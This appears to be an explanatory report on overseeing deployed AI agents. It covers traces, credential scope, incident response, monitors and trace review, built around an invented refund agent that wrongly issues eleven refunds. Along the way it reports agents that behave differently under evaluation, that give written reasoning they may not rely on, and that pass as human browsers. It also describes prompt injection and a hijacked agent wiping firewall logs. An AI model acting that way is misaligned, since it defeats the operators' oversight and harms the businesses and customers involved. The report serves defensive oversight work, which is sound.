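# Overseeing AI agents in use: trace review, credential tracking and incident response

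## Agents, traces, credentials and incidents: the basic concepts

An AI agent is an AI model together with software that lets it take actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. The model reads the situation and chooses a step. The software carries the step out, for example by querying a database or sending an email, and returns the result, on which the model bases its next choice. The definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute and two US security agencies, is much the same, except that it also covers systems in which several sub-agents work together. ("Super intelligence" is the term these agencies now use for AI.)

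An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. Once the agent is in use, the operator can read records of what it did, track the keys and tokens it holds, and respond when something goes wrong. These activities grew out of practices that are older than AI agents and rest on assumptions that agents do not meet.

### Why approval before launch does not settle the matter

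Companies usually test software, approve it, and test it again when someone changes the code. But much of what determines an agent's behaviour changes while the code stays the same.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and because the surrounding text and the agent's environment vary. A passed test is therefore a sample of the agent's behaviour, and it may be an unrepresentative one, since the agencies warn that some agents behave differently during evaluation.

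Strangers often write the inputs that an agent reads. Some of them use prompt injection, which means planting instructions for the model in an email or web page that the agent will read. The model may also change when its vendor retires the version that the operator tested. Tools change too, and some load new software packages as they run.

An agent's permissions can become outdated without anyone noticing. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. Over the following months, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output, though nobody widens its permissions. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies want systems to check an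 agent's authority at each action, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many useful jobs, including refunds, are already hard to fit within that limit.

### One run of a refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop uses a support agent to read customers' tickets, look up orders and issue refunds. Handling these tickets is a workflow, meaning a recurring job given to one or more agents. Each execution from start to finish is a run, and the shop has 200 runs a day. The shop instructs the agent to refund damaged or missing goods and to pass any refund above $100 to a person.

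On Tuesday morning a customer writes that a kettle has arrived with a cracked lid. The run takes thirteen seconds:

| Time | Step | Result | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:07 | Read the ticket | Complaint about a cracked kettle | Ticket token, read only |
| 10:02:11 | Model call | Choice: look up the order | Model vendor's key |
| 10:02:13 | Look up the order | Kettle, $38, delivered Monday | Order database key, read only |
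| 10:02:18 | Model call | Choice: refund $38 | Model vendor's key |
| 10:02:20 | Issue the refund | Payment system accepts | Payments key, refunds of any amount |

The table is a simplified trace, the ordered record of a run: model calls and tool calls, their inputs and results, and the times.

Its last column lists credentials. A credential is anything that proves to a system that an agent may act there, such as a password, key, token or certificate, and its scope is the list of actions it permits. The payments key has a wide scope because it allows refunds of any amount to any customer. The $100 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, so the payment system does not enforce it. The agent's reach is everything it could read or change with the credentials it holds. Here that means every ticket, every order and the money in the shop's payment account, although this run touched only one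 order and $38.

An hour later, another customer asks for a refund on a broken lamp "and the other one that came broken". The agent finds eleven past orders and refunds them all, for $640 in total, though only two had arrived damaged. Each refund was below $100, the key was valid, every call succeeded, and the customer had asked in good faith. This is still an incident, which is an event in which an agent causes harm or breaks the limits set for it, with or without an attacker. If the payment system had refused the nine mistaken refunds for some unrelated reason, the event would have been a near-miss.

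### Logs and distributed tracing

Software has long written logs, which are lists of events with times. Logs become hard to use when one request passes through many machines. Google met this problem early, and *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes its solution. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team, so an engineer who saw that searches had become slow could not tell which service was at fault. Dapper attached a shared identifier to all the work done for one request and recorded which step had caused which, so engineers could reconstruct its whole path. Agent traces have inherited this structure.

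Dapper was meant mostly for finding slow or faulty components, which shaped what it recorded. It traced only a fraction of requests to avoid slowing down Google's services, and Sigelman and colleagues found that one request in thousands was enough for many uses. To protect privacy, it left out the contents of messages and stored only the names of the procedures that programs called, though developers could add further details.

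Sampling traces and leaving out their contents both make sense for conventional software, whose code fixes what it does with a given input. A slow component is slow in thousands of requests, so a small sample will catch it. An engineer who knows which procedure ran can read its code to learn what it did. Neither practice works for the refund agent, whose code does not fix what it does in this way. If the shop kept one run in a thousand, it would keep one trace every five days, and almost certainly not the one with the eleven refunds. A trace without contents would show eleven calls to the refund procedure but not the sentence in the ticket that led to them, and an engineer could not find that reason in any code.

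The operator of an agent therefore has to keep the contents, which brings back the privacy problem that Google's engineers had avoided. The shop's traces now hold customers' names, complaints and purchases. Finding what matters in them is also hard, because agents' logs are large, often repetitive and loosely structured, according to the Australian Signals Directorate guidance.

### Service accounts and access tokens

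Identity management is the practice of establishing who is calling a system and what the caller may do there. It was developed for two kinds of caller, people and conventional programs. A person logs in and then exercises judgment. For example, a shop employee whose account allows refunds of any amount still knows the refund policy and answers to a manager. A conventional program has no judgment and uses a service account, which is an account that belongs to software. Its developers know which calls its code makes, so an administrator can allow only those calls, as the principle of least privilege requires. A person can also use an access token to let a program act on their behalf within a stated scope.

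An agent holds accounts and tokens like a program but chooses its actions somewhat like a person, and safeguards designed for programs or for people do not quite fit it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe how existing standards might be extended to agents. They list OAuth, the common standard for access tokens; OpenID Connect, which handles logins; and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other systems can verify cryptographically. They want access systems to be able to tell agents from people, and they want each agent tied to the user it acts for.

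Much of the paper consists of questions. A central one is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need. The shop has this problem too. Most runs need one refund, but occasionally a customer has received three broken parcels. Limiting the key to one refund per run would not cover that customer, but leaving it unlimited allowed the eleven refunds.

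These questions remain open. NIST took comments on the paper from February to April 2026. By November it had published a summary of the comments on the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but it was still inviting feedback and had not yet drafted a project description. Meanwhile, operators are adapting rules written for people and conventional programs.

### The incident response cycle

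Most security teams respond to incidents using some version of NIST Special Publication 800-61. Its second revision, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), presented incident response as a cycle of four phases. A team prepares; detects and analyses an incident; contains and removes it and restores the systems; and then meets to draw lessons, which feed into the next round of preparation.

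Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the third revision, gave up the circle. In 2012, they write, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months, so lessons cannot wait until it is over. The new model uses the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect are continuing work that goes on whether or not there is an incident. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Improvement, a category within Identify, takes in lessons from all six at any time. The old phases and the new functions correspond as follows, with the refund agent as the example:

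| Phase in revision 2 | Functions in revision 3 | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Decide who may stop the agent; list its credentials; narrow the payments key |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; Improvement | Notice eleven refunds in one run and find the cause |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover; Improvement | Halt runs, revoke the key, correct the refunds, restart |
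| Post-incident activity | Improvement | Rewrite the instructions; add a limit per run |

The change suits agents. If the shop left its agent running and waited two weeks for a meeting on lessons learned, the agent would run another 2,800 times under the faulty instructions. Revision 3 is less helpful on the details. Nelson and colleagues decided that handling procedures change too often, and differ too much between technologies, to include in a fixed document, so a team has to write its own procedure for stopping an agent.

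Revision 3 is also written largely with a human attacker in mind. Its definition of an incident, which comes from US federal law, includes any violation of an organisation's security or acceptable use policies, so on a generous reading the eleven refunds might qualify. But all seven of its examples involve an attacker, whereas the shorter list that Cichonski and colleagues gave in 2012 included a user who exposes sensitive information through file sharing. The practical advice is also mostly about attacks. Eradication means deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the weaknesses that the attacker exploited, and recovery means clean backups and new passwords. The shop has no malware or breached account, and a clean backup would bring back the same agent with the same instructions. Containment, meaning the first actions to stop an incident from spreading, applies much better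 to the shop, as does the advice to decide in advance who has the authority to shut a system down.

NIST staff discussed this gap at a workshop in May 2026. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, distinguished attacks on AI systems from harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of those systems, and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was more cautious and asked which actual incidents would justify new text. NIST SP 800-61 is meant for response teams in every organisation, whether or not they use AI. By October, NIST, NSA and CISA had a separate term, "control incident", for cases in which the AI system is the source of the problem. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

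### Why each practice needs the other two

On Wednesday the shop's finance team notices the extra $640. The payment system's log lists eleven refunds, with their times and the name of the key. Suppose the shop has given the same key to the support agent, the returns department's software and an employee's script for bulk corrections. The log then shows only that someone with the key made the refunds. A trace of the agent's run would help, but unless it identifies the credential used at each step, it does not show whose authority the agent was using, and nobody can confidently match it to the payment records. One aim of Booth and colleagues' project is therefore to link each logged action to the identity of the agent behind it, and they also ask how to bind it to a person's authorisation. An identifier does not prove that an action was legitimate, however. In the procurement scenario, the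 attacker's payments ran under a trusted agent's identity, so the logs looked legitimate, which delayed detection.

Containing an incident depends on credential records. Revoking the payments key takes a minute if someone knows which key it is and what else will stop working. Here, revoking it also stops the returns department, which uses the same key. If each agent had its own key, the shop could have cut off the agent alone.

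Once the agent has stopped, the shop needs the traces to undo the damage. The agent issued well over a hundred refunds on Tuesday, nearly all of them correct. The staff can search the traces for every run that contained more than one refund, and perhaps find two more from the week before that nobody had noticed. Without traces, they could only let everything stand or go through the day's tickets by hand. The search is harder when several agents share a job. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a payment that goes wrong after planning, retrieval and execution agents have each made part of the decision. The logs are so fragmented that investigators struggle to establish which part caused the error.

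The safety of the traces depends on how narrow the agent's credentials are. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access to its file systems so it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore recommend running agents in enclaves from which they cannot write to the logs.

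## 2023 to 2025: proposals for visible agents and the first standard traces

Researchers proposed ways of keeping records of agents before most organisations had any. In December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They wanted at least one person or company to answer for every uncompensated harm that an agent directly causes. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the assistant's operator could have required approval for purchases, the airline could have asked for a human's consent, and the user could have done the shopping, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues hoped that agreed baseline practices would show who had failed to do their part.

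They offered seven practices as a start. Operators or users should test whether an agent suits its task and require approval for its most consequential actions, and developers should give models cautious defaults. The other four practices concern agents in use. Users should be able to see what an agent is doing, a second model should monitor it, others should be able to trace its actions to a person, and someone should always be able to stop it. Stopping an agent could mean ending its run or only taking away one power, for example by revoking its financial credentials. Stopping an agent should also stop any sub-agents it has started.

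The suggestion closest to later trace review was to give the user a ledger of the agent's actions. A ledger slows the agent less than approval does, so it can cover many more actions. But the user reads it too late to prevent any of them, so Shavit and colleagues thought that actions left to later review should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. The shop's refunds are hard to reverse, because the shop has to ask the customer for the money back.

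The paper listed unanswered questions for each practice. None of the practices dealt with attackers who hijack an agent, a problem that Shavit and colleagues expected would need separate practices.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers regulators, other companies and the public as well as the agent's user. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and examines three ways of getting it.

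An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. It could be a line in the header of a request to a payment system, or a watermark on an image, though hostile users can often remove watermarks. The identifier could also link to an "agent card" that lists test results for the underlying model, the agent's permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. If a regulator heard that an agent was running financial scams, it could use the identifier from a transaction to find the card, then ask the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down.

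Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, so that the operator or a tool's provider can step in. It does not require storing the activity. But it catches only problems that a monitor can recognise immediately, so it works best for clear rules such as spending limits. A monitor that watches several agents can also detect patterns that no single agent shows. For instance, if different sellers' agents begin to move their prices together, they may be colluding.

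Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs. They help with investigations and can reveal harms that build up slowly. A hiring agent's bias, for example, may become apparent only across many decisions. Chan and colleagues left open how detailed the logs should be, from brief summaries to records of everything the agent does, but suggested more detailed logs for riskier work.

### Objections to making agents visible

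Chan and colleagues argued that if agents take over people's shopping, correspondence and banking, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. It may also be easier to collect than information about people, because the activity passes through a small number of operators. Governments or operators could use it for surveillance. Shavit and colleagues shared this worry and added that users who know they are being monitored may censor themselves. Business customers already wanted less recording, and some cloud companies offered language models without logging, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours.

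Chan and colleagues argued that operators should collect information in proportion to risk and limit who can read it. A regulator that wants to know how widely people use agents may need only statistics. An investigator could work with records without names, or show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator, before seeing a particular user's records. Shavit and colleagues proposed a similar compromise for identifiers. Agents could stay anonymous in many settings, but a bank could refuse to deal with an agent whose user it could not identify. These rules offer little protection against a government that rewrites them or a thief who steals the records, so deciding what to collect in the first place matters more.

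Some agents have no large provider. A user can download a model and run it privately, or build an agent from several companies' parts, none of which looks significant alone. Chan and colleagues therefore considered what else these agents depend on. Many run on rented computers, and a cloud company could notice a very large deployment and ask the customer to prove it had adopted visibility measures. Nearly all need tools, and a tool provider such as a bank could reject requests that lack an identifier from a trusted operator. However, the cloud company would not notice a small deployment, and an agent can avoid the bank's check by using its website as a person would.

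Both checks would also concentrate power. A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so watching their customers for agents would mean watching much of society. If useful tools turned away uncertified agents, users would feel strong pressure to accept the certified companies' terms, including invasive logging. Chan and colleagues suggested voluntary standards and free, open-source identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Governments could also require identifiers only for dangerous tools, or count compliance in an operator's favour when deciding liability. Chan and colleagues conceded that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use, though detecting it was one of their main reasons for wanting visibility. They did not call for anyone to adopt the three measures immediately.

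### What developers had adopted by the end of 2025

The AI Agent Index, a public database of agents on the market, gives some idea of what developers adopted. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found in the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, that developers published plenty about their agents' capabilities but little about safety. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) described 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. They studied fewer systems than the first edition covered, in more depth, so comparing the two editions' figures does not show a trend.

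Logs were the most widespread of the three measures. Ten of the 30 agents gave detailed traces of their actions along with the model's reasoning, and six showed only summaries of the reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

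Identifiers were rarer. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven developers published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise their agents. Six agents used names resembling those of the Chrome browser, which made their traffic look like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify where they came from. Some developers have commercial reasons to avoid identification. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity has argued that AI assistants work "just like a human assistant" and so may ignore the rules that websites set for automated visitors.

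Staufer and colleagues also found documented ways to stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents acted autonomously and had no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents at once but not a single agent, so during an incident the customer would have to halt its working agents along with the faulty one.

These figures come from public documents and correspondence with developers, only four of whom sent substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so some agents may have undocumented features. The index also leaves out agents that organisations build for their own use. Those organisations decide what to record, and by 2025 they could follow an emerging standard.

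### How a trace is built

A trace consists of spans, each of which is one timed step of a run, such as a model call or the use of a tool. Each span carries a trace identifier shared by every span in the run, its own identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the span in which it took place. The span for the whole run has no parent. Software can use these identifiers to arrange the spans in a tree, even if they arrive out of order or from different machines. When an agent calls another system, it can also send the identifiers in a standard format, W3C Trace Context, so that the other system's spans join the same tree.

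The trace below uses the shop's eleven refunds as a short example. Its first span would also name the agent and its version, and each model call would name the model. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

| Span | Parent | Start | Operation | Arguments or input | Result or output | Tokens in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11:04:02 | Run the support agent | Ticket 8812 | Reply to the customer | |
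| 2 | 1 | 11:04:02 | Tool: read ticket | Ticket 8812 | Broken lamp "and the other one that came broken" | |
| 3 | 1 | 11:04:03 | Model call | Instructions and ticket | Choice: find the customer's orders | 1,450 / 40 |
| 4 | 1 | 11:04:05 | Tool: find orders | Customer 4471, all dates | Eleven orders, $640 in total | |
| 5 | 1 | 11:04:06 | Model call | All of the above | Choice: refund all eleven | 2,300 / 420 |
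| 6 to 16 | 1 | 11:04:12 to 11:04:22 | Tool: issue refund (eleven spans) | One order number and amount in each | Accepted | |
| 17 | 1 | 11:04:23 | Model call | All of the above | Choice: tell the customer | 2,900 / 90 |

An investigator can read the trace upwards from the refunds. The refund tool did what the agent's software requested. The search in span 4 returned accurate data, but the data covered every order the customer had ever placed and contained nothing about damage. The mistake first appears in span 5, where the model selected the whole list for refund. The shop now knows to change the search or the instructions and can leave the payment system alone.

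The trace does not fully explain span 5. Many models write out reasoning before they choose an action, and the operator can record it. Shavit and colleagues thought this useful but warned that models sometimes do not rely on the reasoning they write. They also expected that an agent asked afterwards to justify itself would make up an explanation. An investigator should therefore treat written reasoning as a lead and check it against the inputs and results.

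### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Without a standard, one developer might store the model's name under "model" and another under "modelName", and an operator running both programs would have to search for both names. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software collects and exports traces and other measurements. Its working group on generative AI has been defining common names since April 2024, according to OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software. Software that follows these conventions puts the name of the requested model in the field `gen_ai.request.model`.

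OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the common agent operations. Span 1 in the table would be `invoke_agent`, the model calls `chat`, and the tool uses `execute_tool`. The conventions always require the operation and the model's provider. They also require the requested model and the agent's name and version when these are available. They recommend token counts and the name of the model that responded, which can be more specific than the one requested. In OpenTelemetry's examples, "gpt-4-0613" responds to a request for "gpt-4". An investigator who suspects that a vendor changed the model needs the more specific name.

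The instructions and messages, however, are opt-in, which means the software leaves them out unless the operator asks for them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* apply the same rule to search queries and retrieved documents, with a warning that queries may contain sensitive information. These defaults resemble Dapper's and would leave the shop without the wording of the ticket. The operator has to turn on text recording before an incident, since nobody can recover unrecorded text afterwards.

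Sampling, or choosing which traces to keep, is another difficulty. The conventions list the fields that software should fill in as soon as a span begins because they can inform that choice: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of them would have marked the lamp run as worth keeping, because nothing unusual had happened when it began.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reports that an early design recorded each message as a separate event, so long conversations produced a large number of records that were hard to search. OpenTelemetry dropped that design and later added details of tool calls, retrieval, workflows and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. It also renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry advises that older software keep the old names by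 default to avoid breaking existing systems. A company with both old and new agents may therefore have traces that use different names for the same field, and a search for one name will miss the traces that use the other.

Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project had moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. The conventions were still marked "Development", and the repository had no official release as of August 21. Operators can use the conventions now but should note which version each agent follows.

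### Agent-side and system-side records

The trace in the table comes from the agent's own software. The payment system also keeps a log, and the two can disagree. Suppose a refund goes through but the payment system's reply is lost, so the request times out. The agent's software records a failure, tries again and succeeds. The trace now shows one successful refund, while the payment log correctly shows two. The log alone would not show that the second refund was a retry, however. If the log contains a refund that appears in no trace, either someone else used the key or part of the agent's activity is going unrecorded.

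Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 that the operator's logs are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, and the tool provider's logs for understanding what effects the tool had. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) examined a similar split in the records of agents that run commands on a computer. The agent's software can record that the agent issued a command, but this does not prove that the program ran, and it may not show which files the program changed. The operating system can record the program, the files and the network connections, but these records may not identify the agent responsible.

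Matching the two records by time is unsafe because, when several agents work at once, an investigator may blame one for what another did. Wong and Chen think this could be worse than leaving the cause unknown. A shared identifier is much better evidence. If the records share no identifier, Wong and Chen's system, ExecWeave, looks within a limited period for a program that fits the recorded command. It draws a link only if exactly one program fits, and labels the link as an inference.

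In Wong and Chen's tests on Linux, ExecWeave correctly drew no link when it detected several candidate programs. When some evidence was missing, however, a program could wrongly appear to be the only candidate, and ExecWeave could draw a false link. Evidence can easily be missing because the portable version checks which programs are running only at intervals and can miss brief ones. It also made three test workloads take 62% to 409% longer at the median, which an operator might accept for a few high-risk agents but probably not for all of them.

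The shop can avoid most of this guesswork by sending the trace identifier with each refund request, provided that the payment company stores it.

Another advantage of the payment company's log is that the shop cannot edit it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found few reports of traces protected against tampering. An engineer can usually debug without such protection, but an auditor, or a customer in a dispute with the shop, has good reason to want a record that the shop does not control.

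### What a usual trace leaves out

Besides model and tool calls, Wang and colleagues count retrieved documents, memory reads and writes, and messages exchanged with other agents as part of an agent's trace. Traces often lack these additional records, as well as the agent's credential.

Even when the operator has chosen to record retrieved documents, the trace may not show what the agent read. The conventions call for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, but not its text. Suppose the refund agent looks up the shop's returns policy before it decides, and someone corrects the policy the next day. A reviewer who follows the identifier in the trace will then find the corrected policy, which doesn't explain the agent's decision.

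Memory can put more time between an agent's action and its cause. An agent might note in March that a customer "always gets refunds" and act on the note in June. The June trace shows the refund, but the note's origin is in the March trace, which the operator may have deleted. Wang and colleagues add that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it, so even with a full record of what influenced the agent, an investigator must still judge whether the action was warranted.

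Sub-agents act by delegation, which means with authority passed on by a person or another agent. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that ordinary traces cannot show which delegation an action belongs to. Suppose that Ana and Ben have each delegated work to the same group of agents. The operator has two traces, A and B, each containing one action in a file store and one in the payment system. The traces would look the same whether Ana authorised everything in trace A and Ben everything in trace B, or Ana authorised the file actions in both traces and Ben the payments.

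If nothing in the recorded data depends on which delegation each event belongs to, the data are the same whichever assignment is true, so no analysis of them can show which one is. The software therefore has to record the delegation when it acts. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for systems of many agents in which existing trace formats would carry the delegation, the human's objective and the policy that allowed the action.

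OpenTelemetry's main fields for agents identify the agent, its version and the model, but not the credential. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a sample log entry that would fill this gap by linking the session, the step in the agent's plan, the tool call and the access token. With such entries, the shop could list every call that one run made with the payments key. The entry should hold only an identifier for the key, because anyone who could read the key itself in a trace could issue refunds. Linking the key reliably to one agent also depends on identity standards that were still in development.

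### Full records and customers' privacy

An operator can close most of these gaps by recording more, but then its traces reveal more about customers. Retrieved documents or memory, for instance, could add details about people who have nothing to do with the ticket. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends redaction, time limits or keeping only summaries. Operators can also store the text separately and restrict access to it. Each of these measures makes an investigator's work harder in some way.

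Redaction permanently removes sensitive details before storage. Card numbers are easy to find and an investigator rarely needs them, but software may overlook a name in the middle of a complaint. If the shop deletes the complaints altogether, it loses the words "and the other one that came broken", which were the reason for the refunds, and it might also delete an instruction that an attacker had planted. Replacing a name with the same code each time does less damage, since an investigator can still see that two tickets came from the same customer, but whoever holds the list of codes can recover the names.

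When the text is stored separately, the trace keeps the operations, times and token counts, but only a reference to the text. Engineers can then look into a slow or expensive run without reading customers' messages. An investigator has to recombine the two, and if the text is deleted before the trace, some references will point to text that no longer exists.

Restricted access preserves everything but slows investigations. If a manager has to approve each request, the agent may keep issuing refunds while an investigator waits. Approving records one at a time also makes it hard to search many runs at once. The shop could find every run with more than one refund from the operations alone, but it would have to search all the text to find every ticket with similarly ambiguous wording. One solution is emergency access that needs no prior approval but records who used it and why.

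Time limits on keeping traces reduce what a thief could steal and what staff could misuse, but they also remove older records. Chan and colleagues pointed out that some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running, so logs may have to outlast it. If the shop deletes its traces after 30 days and discovers the fault after 60, it can no longer use them to work out which earlier refunds were mistaken. In some cases the law sets a minimum retention period.

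Summaries take up little space and expose less, but whoever writes one has to guess what will matter later. For example, a reasonable summary of the lamp run, such as "Customer reported broken lamps; refund issued", would leave out the number eleven.

An operator can combine several of these remedies. The shop might keep the text of its traces for 30 days under restricted access and the rest for a year. It might also exempt any run under investigation from deletion. After six months, an investigator could still see eleven refunds in one run and match them to the payment log, but the customer's request would have been deleted unless someone had noticed the problem in the first month.

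## 2025 and 2026: reading traces when there are too many to read

Even a small operator soon has more traces than its staff can read. The refund agent completes 200 runs a day, or 6,000 in a month. At five minutes each, reading all of them would take 500 hours, about a month's work for three people. Longer runs take much more time to read. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) paid software experts to mark every error in traces from research and programming agents, which took 30 to 40 minutes per trace.

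Operators therefore have to choose which traces to read. In one workable process, they read a random sample, set rules that raise alerts, and have a model score every trace. People then read the traces that the rules or the model flag, label what they find, and turn confirmed failures into tests. Rules and models that flag traces automatically are called monitors.

The calculations below assume that 0.5% of the shop's runs are bad, which is 30 a month, or one a day. The shop does not know this rate.

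### Random samples

Suppose someone at the shop reads 20 runs picked at random. Each has a 99.5% chance of being good, so the chance that all 20 are good is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of finding a bad run. If they read 20 runs every day, or 600 in a month, the chance of finding at least one bad run rises to 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. On average, though, they will find only three of the month's 30 bad runs and miss the other 27.

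Random samples are better for estimating how common failures are. They also turn up kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for, because reviewers don't choose the runs based on what they think a bad run looks like.

If the reader finds no failures in 600 runs, the failure rate may still be above zero. The shop can calculate how high it could be by solving (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate that would give a clean sample only a 5% chance. The answer is very close to 3/600, or 0.5%. So after a month of reading with no failures found, the shop can say with 95% confidence only that the agent fails in no more than about one run in 200. To lower that limit to one in 2,000, it would need 6,000 clean runs.

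This bound holds only if the reader recognises every bad run and the agent stayed the same all month. It doubles to 1% if the reader notices only half of the bad runs. If the vendor replaced the model on the 15th, the first 300 runs are evidence about a different agent.

### Rules

Rules catch failures the operator can describe in advance. A rule that flags any run with more than one refund would have caught the lamp run as soon as the second refund went through. Rules take little compute and can cover every run, but they miss anything nobody has written a rule for. If the agent refunds $38 for a kettle the customer merely disliked, the trace shows one refund of an ordinary amount, and the rule would not flag it.

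General warning signs, such as an unusually long run, are less dependable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested several on agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer, which is close to the shop's work. They were looking for silent failures, in which the agent leaves the task undone but reports no error and replies fluently. They rated each sign by the chance that it scores a failed run higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Run length scored 0.74 for the airline, where failing agents worked longer before they gave up, but 0.46 for the retailer, where failing runs were slightly shorter. An operator that copies a length limit from one workflow to another may therefore gain nothing.

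### A model that scores every trace

A model can read the text of a run, so it has a chance of noticing that the kettle was not broken. Suppose the shop's monitor catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. Over a month, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Good runs | 119 | 5,851 | 5,970 |
| All runs | 143 | 5,857 | 6,000 |

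Only about one flag in six is correct. There are 199 good runs for every bad one, so even a small error rate among the good runs produces most of the flags. The monitor is still very useful, since 143 runs picked at random would contain fewer than one bad run on average. But staff who have dismissed five false alarms in a row may read the sixth flag carelessly.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more here than catching more failures does. If the monitor caught all 30 bad runs, the share would rise from 17% to 20%. Cutting the proportion of good runs it wrongly flags from 2% to 1% would instead raise the share to 29%.

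The detector that Naagarajan and Streif built has the same problem. When they let it flag 10% of good runs, 25% of its alerts were correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. At the shop's failure rate, about 3% would be correct. They recommend using such a detector to rank runs so that people can review the most suspicious first and stop when time runs out. They also warn that an operator could use a cheap detector to discard failing runs quietly, and want alerts to stay in the audit trail.

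Their detector used the agent model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Operators that rent a model from a vendor usually cannot see these. The detector scored 0.79, against 0.55 for a comparison of the runs' wording. Asking a language model whether the run succeeded is more common, but it did worse than either. The judging model labeled 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence did not separate good runs from bad ones.

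That judge was a fairly small open model with a single prompt, and a stronger one might do better. But part of the problem would remain, because success in these tests depended on the final state of the database, and a successful run could end with the same polite message as a failed one. The shop should therefore give its monitor the payment and order records as well as the conversation.

The six bad runs that the monitor missed are not among the flagged runs, so the shop also has to keep sampling unflagged runs. Reading 600 of those gives only about a 46% chance of finding any of the six.

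### Reading and labelling flagged runs

Reviewing the 143 flagged runs at five minutes each takes 12 hours a month. A person can check things the monitor cannot, for example by asking the customer what arrived broken.

People are often unsure as well. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent 84 hours studying 184 logs of failed runs to name the agent and the step responsible. They had to visit websites themselves to decide whether a web search had failed because the information was missing or because the agent had overlooked it. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their answers and did not always agree on those.

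Operators label failures by category so that they can count them. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, has 14 categories of failure in multi-agent systems. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they derived it from more than 200 traces. Faulty specifications accounted for 42% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 37%, and poor checking of the work for 21%. The collection has since grown to 1,642 traces, with labels from a language model. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses the three groups to decide where checks belong: in the instructions each agent receives, at the handoffs between agents, and in the criteria for calling a job finished.

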